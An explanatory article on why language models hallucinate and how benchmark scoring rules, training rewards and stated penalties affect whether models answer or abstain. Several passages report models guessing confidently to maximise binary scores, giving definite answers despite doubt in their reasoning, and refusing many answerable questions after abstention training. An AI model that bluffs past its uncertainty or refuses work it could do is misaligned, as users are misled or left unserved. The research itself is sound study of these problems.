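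The second model avoids error by being badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. The third is just as badly calibrated but always wrong, so giving up calibration does not make a model truthful.

Pretraining should keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every response above the cut-off by the same factor, then rescaling so that the total is still 1. If the model wrote such responses too often or too rarely, a factor slightly different from 1 would reduce its loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. This fits the very low calibration error that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 before post-training. A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that had learned nothing about language and gave every text the same probability would meet it.

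### Facts that appear once

The theorem is only useful if we know how badly a model must do at recognising valid responses. Kalai and colleagues can work this out for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, by assuming that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.

If a question never came up in training, nothing the model learned depends on its answer, so we can treat the answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The model will then misclassify half of the test on average, whichever dates it accepts or rejects. Doubling this gives an error rate of 100% on unseen questions, before the corrections, so the overall error rate depends on how often such questions arise.

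Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often new facts will appear, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If you remove a random example from the training data, its fact will still appear elsewhere unless it appeared only once. The share of examples whose fact appears exactly once therefore estimates the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

The seen-once share is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training examples. If four examples give Einstein's birthday and one gives Mia's, the share is one in five, even though half of the distinct facts appear once. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once, but they matter because they show how many other facts the training data must have missed.

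With N training examples, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ seen-once share − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions it abstains as often as the training source does, and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate has an upper limit, so we can compare the two. The figures below are for birthdays with a seen-once share of 20% and perfect calibration:

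| Training examples | Any calibrated model errs at least | The memorising learner errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No bound | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

People often shorten the result to "if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model gets at least 20% wrong", as Kalai and colleagues do when they introduce it. This is roughly right for very large samples, though even with unlimited data the formula guarantees a minimum error rate of only 19.5%, because of the 2/E term. With a million examples it guarantees much less, and with fewer than about 330,000 it guarantees nothing. The memorising learner suggests that the true figure is close to 20%, and that the gap comes mainly from the cautious statistics in the proof.

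The rate is also an average over questions, weighted by how often each arises in the training source. A model could give Einstein's birthday correctly every time and still be wrong about nearly every private citizen whose birthday it states. Kalai and colleagues say that error rates may be higher if people's questions differ from those in the training data, though they may not be if people ask mostly about well-known facts.

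### Errors with other causes

A model can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photos. Kalai and colleagues ask us to imagine labelling each photo with the pet's birthday instead. More photos and a better model wouldn't help with a new pet, because its appearance doesn't reveal the date. Spelling is more like telling cats from dogs, which is why large pretrained models rarely misspell words but often invent dates.

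Sometimes a pattern exists but the model is poorly suited to it. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although there is only one. Language models process text in pieces that may contain several letters, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 failed because it was unsuited to the task.

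The same theorem implies that a model must make errors when it writes if no setting of its weights would let it recognise valid responses well. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with the same probabilities, because both end in "out of". If the two beginnings are equally common and the model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

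Errors in the training text are a third cause. The theorem assumes error-free data, but real collections contain misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and a model that predicts the text well will repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues also mention questions whose answers are too hard to compute, such as what a well-encrypted message contains, and questions unlike those in training. For example, a model trained on many copies of the riddle about a pound of feathers may answer a slightly different version incorrectly.

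The right fix depends on the kind of error. Correcting the training text helps with misconceptions, and a reasoning model can count letters. If a birthday isn't in the training text, the system has to look it up or decline to answer, and looking it up works only if somebody has recorded the date.

Language models are notorious for inventing references. Three popular chatbots, for example, each made up a different title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right year. These errors are harder to classify because the bound for patternless facts should be low for references. A paper usually appears on its author's web page, in a CV and in other papers' references, so few references should appear only once in the training data.

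This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, which would make this a case of an unsuitable model. That is plausible, but they infer it without measuring how often references appear in training data. The bound treats a fact as known after one appearance, and a real network may need many more to remember a title exactly. If so, the seen-once share could badly underestimate errors about moderately rare facts.

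### Tests of the relationship

Developers rarely release the training data of commercial models, so researchers have tested the theory on small models whose data they control. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound that Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024, which did not cover questions or abstentions. They began with models that predict each item in a list from the item before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Such a model can easily switch from one film's details to another's partway through a list and produce a false combination.

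As the seen-once share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to 50%. It rose half as fast because miscalibration also increased, which the bound allows for.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, models hallucinated less when fewer of the facts in their training data appeared only once. This fits the theory, but the exact relationship varied with the data and the type and size of model, so a developer can't calculate a hallucination rate from the share of such facts alone. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* suggests that developers can estimate hallucination rates from simple counts of the training data if the model is calibrated well enough.

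The condition in that 2026 paper matters because a model can become worse calibrated and hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns produced this effect deliberately. When they repeated 5% of the training biographies ten times late in training, the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The repetition made the model overconfident about facts it had seen, so it produced unseen combinations less often.

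That figure should not be generalised to chatbots, because late repetition increased hallucination in the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Early repetition reduced hallucination in those models, but only by 8 to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may keep bringing up the repeated facts, and that repetition could make it worse at learning general rules. Their reviewers' initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala, so this was not an especially adversarial test of the theory.

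### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Lauren Leffer's 2024 article in *Scientific American* had the headline "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". Kalai and Vempala made a narrower claim in the title of their 2024 paper, that calibrated language models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues answer the broader claim with a counterexample, a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, adds 3 and 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, so by their theorem it must be badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

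The counterexample refutes the claim that every language system must hallucinate. It doesn't show that a general assistant could stop hallucinating and still be useful, because the system in the counterexample answers very few questions. A useful assistant would have to identify the questions it is likely to get wrong and decline only those. More knowledge can make those questions harder to identify. Kalai and colleagues note that a model with no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

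Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They say a model "innovates" if it can produce any statement that was not in its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

The proof is short. Suppose that at most one in 1,000 unseen statements is true, and that the training data give no clue which ones are. Then any unseen statement the model can produce has at least a 99.9% chance of being false. Das and Srivastava also derive a minimum rate of false output. If 10% of the model's output consists of unseen statements, then with 95% probability at least 9.8% of its output is false. Adding training data doesn't lower this minimum, so more data helps only if it leads the model to produce fewer unseen statements.

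The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava state that the framework does not account for meaning and treats anything the training source could have produced as a fact. The assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but fails for arithmetic, where the calculator correctly computes sums that nobody has written down. A weaker version of the result still holds if some unseen statements are somewhat more likely to be true than others, but not if the model can work out which ones are true.

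Das and Srivastava tested a case that breaks the assumption, using simple word-prediction models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new statements closely tracked the share that people and AI judges marked as hallucinations. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, which tests for nonsense more than for plausible falsehood. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a modern model's new statements are true.

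Another line of theory studies languages with some structure. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that an algorithm given only valid examples can eventually produce only new, valid strings without identifying the language. Later work found that avoiding invalid strings can mean giving up much of the language's variety. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for some collections of languages, no algorithm can get below a given hallucination rate, however little of the language it covers. The result assumes that the algorithm must keep producing strings, so it doesn't apply to a system that can abstain.

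Kalai and colleagues' 2025 and 2026 papers address two of the simplifications in the 2024 framework by adding questions and allowing "I don't know" as a valid response. They keep others, such as counting a long biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. If a biography contains ten independent claims, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, it has an 89% chance of containing at least one error, so the error rate depends a lot on whether we count biographies or claims.

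The theorems also describe a model that learns only from examples of text. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether statements are true could reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements. Post-training can provide such feedback, but it won't remove the errors as long as developers use scores that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

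## Setting the points for right, wrong and withheld answers

Binary grading gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong or withheld one, so a system that doesn't know an answer scores higher on average by guessing whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a blind guess at someone's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point, compared with zero for admitting ignorance.

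Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the system believes about the question. Suppose the system knows which responses are plausible and knows that the grader will accept at least one of them, but doesn't know which. The responses' chances of being accepted must then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a chance above zero, and giving it scores better on average than abstaining. The argument doesn't depend on how the system works, and they point out that even a system that can search the web gains by guessing when its search finds nothing. The main exception is a question whose answer key lists "can't be determined" as the correct choice, as some tests of social bias do.

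### From a penalty to a threshold

A penalty for errors makes abstaining worthwhile when the system is unsure. Let p be the probability that its answer is right. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

A designer who starts with a threshold can find the matching penalty from L = t/(1 − t). The last column below shows what happens to an answer with an 80% chance of being right:

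| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of an 80% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. This is a misprint, since the formula in the same passage gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, so a designer who copied it would reward answers with a 70% chance of being right, even though that is below the intended threshold.

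The same thresholds are possible without negative marks. If a correct answer earns R points, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, the threshold is (A − W)/(R − W). Scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 therefore give the same threshold, 0.75, as scores of 1, 0 and −3. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training reward that is fixed at 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and adjusted for "I don't know". Setting the reward for "I don't know" to 0.5 would again give a threshold of 0.75.

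Kalai and colleagues credit this approach to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. Exams have used it too, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American Mathematics Competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests in the United States. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five choices, so a blind guess was worth 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 points on average. Answering raised a student's expected score only if their chance of being right was above 0.2, a threshold unrelated to how much harm a wrong answer might do.

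### One test under four penalties

A system taking a 100-question test might have a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it will average 57 + 12 = 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones. If it abstains on the 40 hard questions, it will average 57 right and 3 wrong.

| Error penalty L | Answers all 100 | Abstains on the hard 40 |
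|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 57 |
| 1 | 38 | 54 |
| 3 | −24 | 48 |
| 9 | −210 | 30 |

Under binary grading, the system that makes ten times as many mistakes scores 12 points higher. The two strategies tie at a penalty of about 0.43, where the threshold equals the system's 30% chance of answering a hard question correctly. Above a penalty of 19, the threshold exceeds 95%, and the system would score best by abstaining on all 100 questions.

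The penalty helps only if the system can identify which questions are hard. If it wrongly estimates that it has an 80% chance of being right on the hard 40, it will still answer them when L is 3, and will score −24. Training or testing with a penalty therefore rewards both answering correctly and judging how reliable those answers are, while accuracy measures only the first.

A benchmark maintainer doesn't have to choose a single penalty, L, for wrong answers. Anyone who knows how many answers were right, wrong and withheld can calculate the score for any L. An accuracy of 69% alone isn't enough, because the remaining 31% could be all errors or all abstentions.

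### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, using the versions they found online in June 2025. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard, which test knowledge and reasoning, mostly with multiple-choice questions
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, which consist of mathematics problems
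- IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows instructions such as a minimum length
- SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's repair to a program passes a set of tests
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields

In the tenth, WildBench, an AI grader marks replies to real user requests out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some faults, which may include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" could score below a partly made-up answer, though they didn't test this.

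Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent tests do give credit for abstaining. But the argument is about the tests that developers compete on, so choosing benchmarks by influence seems reasonable.

Practice may have changed since June 2025. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Kalai and colleagues think this is arguably better than a threshold of zero, though not right for every use. They also mention Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, which reported accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, although the test's creators had not intended accuracy to be the main figure. The two developers' reports differ, and neither shows that a public leaderboard has changed its ranking rule. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026)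 still proposed four reforms to how benchmarks treat abstention.

SimpleQA provides a good example of why the choice matters. Kalai and colleagues compare OpenAI's o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, a newer and smaller member of the GPT-5 family. The last three rows below follow from their percentages, counting a score of 100 as every answer right:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
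| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score, L = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score, L = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score, L = 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older model is slightly more accurate, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts the newer model ahead. A later run by Kalai and colleagues gave somewhat different percentages, but a penalty of less than a tenth of a point was still enough to do this. When they told both models to make their best guess, the newer one was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy before had come from abstaining more often.

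The newer model's score is still negative at L = 1 because it was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, below the threshold of 50%. It would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so these error rates don't describe ordinary use. The two models also differ in many ways besides how often they abstain, so the comparison can't show that leaderboards caused o4-mini to guess.

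### Binary grading as a training reward

Experiments that use binary grading as a reward during training provide better evidence about cause. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning reward the model only for a correct result.

A common method has the model attempt each question several times, then reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. Suppose ten attempts at a question produce two right answers, five wrong ones and three abstentions. The table shows how far each type of attempt is above or below the average under two rewards:

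| Attempt | Binary (1, 0, 0) | Three-way (1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Abstention | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Wrong | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The binary reward discourages abstentions as much as errors. If none of the ten attempts is right, the binary reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from the question. The three-way reward would still score the abstentions above the errors. *TruthRL* (2025) compares the two in training and reports that the binary reward quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing, while the three-way reward kept it at a meaningful level.

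The habit of answering can also spread to questions that have no answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four fairly small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, and every model declined less often after training. On word problems with missing information, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

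Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" as the response to these. Another model had created them by deleting a key number or making similar changes. After this training, the same Qwen model declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. The smallest model's behavior hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

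The Qwen model's rate of declining rose from 9% to 99% on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. However, all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have done at least as well.

Song and colleagues' reward doesn't penalise errors. On an answerable problem, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both still score 0. The added unanswerable problems only make "I don't know" the correct response some of the time. Suppose a share q of problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell which. The expected reward is then q for declining and (1 − q)p for answering, where p is the chance of solving an answerable problem. If q is 10%, the model should decline when p is below about 11%. If q is 50%, it should decline unless p is 100%. This may partly explain why accuracy on answerable problems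 tended to fall as Song and colleagues added more unanswerable ones.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by researchers at Meta, covers more kinds of question. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is not given. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning.

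The 24% figure is only indirect evidence about binary rewards. It comes from two pairs of models, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* also notes, and both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' worked solutions rather than from a reward for correct answers. Tulu 3's checkpoints allow a more direct test. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved after training on example replies and on preferences, then declined after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify. They hypothesize that rewarding clear-cut answers affected how the model handled uncertain or unanswerable questions.

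Later work mostly supports the finding about reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares six pairs of models and finds a wider gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning models. It also finds that rewarding efficient reasoning can improve abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't act on the difference. If so, better incentives may help these models more than better knowledge would.

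But adding a penalty can also go wrong. *KARL* (2026) confirms that a binary reward suppresses abstention, but also finds that it improves accuracy by making the model try. With fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model abstained too much early in training and never recovered. Once the model abstains every time it is given a question, all its responses score 0, so it has no better response to learn from. Knox and colleagues' inexperienced car, which learns never to move, has the same problem, and their suggestion of starting with a small penalty might help here too.

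A binary reward doesn't have to favour guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes one that gives 0 to any reply that contradicts the documents a search has found, and 1 to everything else, including "I don't know". By the general formula, its threshold is 1, so on this reward alone abstaining is never worse than answering. The training therefore needs other ways to keep the model useful, including a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

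Some researchers think better training could solve the problem without changing benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* says it would drop its claim that benchmark reform is necessary if training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark. Song and colleagues' results partly support the objection, since a small change to the training data had a large effect. However, their more cautious models lost up to 10 percentage points of accuracy on tests of answerable questions. A developer who adopted the method could therefore fall in accuracy rankings, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the main scoreboards to change.

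### Scoring a stated probability

Instead of choosing a threshold, a designer can ask the system to state a probability with each answer and score the probability too. The best-known way to do this is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

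If the true probability of being right is p, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a system believes an answer has probability p of being right and states probability q, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The stated probability affects only the first term, which is zero only when q equals p, so honesty gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

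Squaring the difference between q and the outcome matters. If the score used the plain difference, a system with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 points on average by stating 70%, but only 0.30 by claiming certainty. A designer could easily choose this simpler score and end up rewarding exaggeration.

The Brier score alone gives the system no reason to answer correctly, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues therefore give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. If the system honestly states its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward favours both accuracy and honesty.

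Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, explains that the logarithmic score is a problem because its penalty has no upper limit. Suppose the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right. Under the logarithmic score, giving that answer and honestly stating that probability has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 gets 0, so the system does better by being wrong on purpose. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.25, and the deliberately wrong answer still gets 0.

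In Damani and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their reward kept accuracy high and substantially improved calibration, including on tests unlike the training data. These results are encouraging because a well-calibrated probability lets people with different stakes use the same system. Someone who would set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 can act on any answer above 50%, and someone who would set it at 9 can wait for 90%.

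The method does little to discourage exaggerated confidence near certainty, which matters most to users with high penalties for wrong answers. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right and the system states 99%, the exaggeration lowers its expected score by only 0.09², or about 0.008 points. A user with a penalty of 49 has a threshold of 98% and would rely on that answer, even though its expected value to them is 0.9 − 0.1 × 49 = −4. To protect such users, a designer would need a score that penalizes false confidence near certainty more heavily, or a separate check on answers in that range.

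People also have to read the probability and act on it. It may be better to withhold low-confidence answers from users who ignore the warnings. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could hallucinate every time and still be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer a confidence of 0%. The calibration error that Humanity's Last Exam publishes beside its accuracy figure therefore doesn't measure hallucination. Stating probabilities can also sound absurd in conversation, as when a system says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

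### Who should choose the penalty

The Model Spec's ranking of right, withheld and wrong answers doesn't fix a value for L, so somebody has to choose one. Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They expect developers to disagree about any unstated penalty. They propose stating the threshold in each test question, even if it is somewhat arbitrary or random, so that every model is scored by the same known rule. In a talk on this work, Santosh Vempala also said the threshold could change with the context.

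This makes a test fair, but a developer still has to choose a threshold for questions that don't state one, and users rarely say how sure they want the system to be. Using an average penalty can hurt the people who have the most to lose. Suppose 100 people ask a question that the system has an 80% chance of answering correctly. The right penalty is 1 for 90 of them and 9 for the other 10. The average penalty is 1.8, which gives a threshold of 64%, so the system answers everyone. The 90 gain an average of 0.6 points each and the 10 lose an average of 1 point each, for a total of 44. If the system abstained for the 10, the total would be 54.

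No single party has all the information needed to make that distinction. The user may know what they plan to do with the answer, a hospital or a quiz company knows what its product is for, and the developer has the best evidence of how often the system is right. It might be sensible for the developer to set a default, the business that deploys the system to adjust it for its own product, and the user to ask for more or less caution. The user shouldn't have complete freedom, though, because a wrong answer can harm other people, such as the passengers in a lift whose load limit the user asked about.

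A benchmark maintainer has less information than any of them, but also less need to choose a single penalty. Reporting results at several penalties would let a hospital and a quiz company each use the results for the penalty that suits them. It would also expose a model that looks good at only one penalty.

### Penalties and useless refusals

The usual objection to heavy penalties is that they produce systems that refuse to answer. In the example with 100 questions, any penalty above 19 makes it best to abstain on everything, which gives up 57 right answers to avoid 3 wrong ones. That could be a good trade for drug doses, but it would make the system worthless for film trivia.

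Recent evidence suggests this happens in practice. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that answer from both retrieved documents and what they learned in training. One fine-tuned model, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the questions where it should have, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the share of those it got right fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. A larger version showed much the same pattern.

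Trust-Align 3B's extra abstentions on answerable questions seem to have fallen on easy and hard ones almost alike. When it attempted an answerable question, it was right 52.2% of the time, against 50.3% for the original model. By comparison, abstaining on the hard 40 in the 100-question example raises accuracy on attempted questions from 69% to 95%. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves a model along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off.

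This test used models trained to abstain and doesn't isolate the effect of any particular penalty, but it shows why a designer should check coverage and accuracy on attempted questions together. If coverage falls and that accuracy rises sharply, the system is mostly declining questions it would have answered wrongly, and a lower penalty would bring back some answers if users want them. If that accuracy barely moves, changing the penalty won't help much, because the system can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

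The points for abstaining could also distinguish between kinds of non-answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, since a system can also hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question. When someone asks about the dog's medicine, "How much does she weigh?" is far more useful than "I don't know", but a three-way score gives both 0. A designer could give the question 0.2 points. With an error penalty of 1, this would raise the confidence needed to answer from 50% to 60% and reward the system for asking the dog's weight before suggesting a dose.

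## Testing whether changed scores change behaviour

A developer who has chosen the points for right, wrong and withheld answers can state them in the prompt or use them as a reward in training. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. Stating the points in the prompt has had the least reliable effect. Training and filtering have both reduced errors, but each has failed badly in some experiments.

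### Telling the model the score

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. They gave the models only the question in one condition, and in the other they added the credit for abstaining and the threshold it implied. For example, with an error penalty of 3, they told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and with a penalty of 0, they told it never to abstain.

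They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below gives the average score without this check, then with it:

| Model | Accuracy, score not stated | Accuracy, score stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
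| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't state the score, the check lowered every model's accuracy. We can work out how often GPT-5 was wrong from its accuracy and its score at L = 1, which is its right answers minus its wrong ones. With the check, its right answers fell from about 49% of the questions to 42%, and its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see the 7 right answers lost per 100 questions but miss the 30 wrong answers avoided.

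When the prompt stated the score, the check helped all four models at every penalty tested. Kalai and colleagues conclude that stating the score gives developers a reason to adopt such methods. This seems right for positive penalties. At a penalty of 0, however, the model had instructions not to abstain, so it used the check to choose the better of its two answers. The small gains in accuracy there come from having two attempts, and don't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

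The table also separates the effect of stating the score from the effect of the check. At L = 1, stating the score alone raised GPT-5's result from 0.05 to 0.18, and the check alone raised it to 0.28. Both together raised it to 0.30, so stating the score added little to the check's effect. For Grok 4, stating the score worked about as well as the check.

The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. At a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, even though the prompt set 75% as the minimum confidence for answering.

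Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found an even weaker response. They told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The questions came from tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and these rates hardly changed with the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question.

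The two experiments used different models, wording and questions, so we can't tell why the results differ. One possible reason is that a model can detect that it lacks information about an obscure vice-president more easily than it can detect a mistake in its own long calculation.

### Why abstaining more is not obeying the threshold

A model follows a stated threshold if it answers exactly when its estimate of its chance of being right is above that threshold. Moon points out that this requires the model to treat abstaining as an available reply, have a usable estimate of that chance, and compare the estimate with the threshold. A prompt can easily get the model to treat abstaining as available without affecting the other two abilities.

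Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 30 questions, an 80% chance on another 30, and a 60% chance on the remaining 40. The table compares a model that obeys the threshold with one that answers the same nine of its best questions whatever the threshold is:

| Threshold | Obedient model answers | Its score | Fixed model answers | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (L = 1) | 100 | 53 | 9 | 8.1 |
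| 0.75 (L = 3) | 60 | 30 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 (L = 9) | 30 | 15 | 9 | 4.5 |

The fixed model abstains 91% of the time and makes few errors, so it looks very cautious on a test with a single threshold. We have to repeat the test with a different threshold to see that the threshold does not affect the model's behaviour.

Moon ran this test on 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered more often when errors were penalised more heavily. The instruction also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt stated no scoring rule.

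Abstention was already at 93% under the lowest threshold, which left little room for it to rise. Four of the eight other open models Moon tested had more room, since they abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same line. Raising the threshold still increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Checking individual decisions is a stricter test. A model whose estimate of being right doesn't depend on the threshold should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, one checkpoint did this on 40% of questions, and the average was 13.5%. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the wording of the threshold may have changed the model's estimate.

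Moon then told the models how likely their answers were to be right, so they didn't have to estimate it. Each prompt showed a model its own answer, this probability and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold hardly changed how often they abstained.

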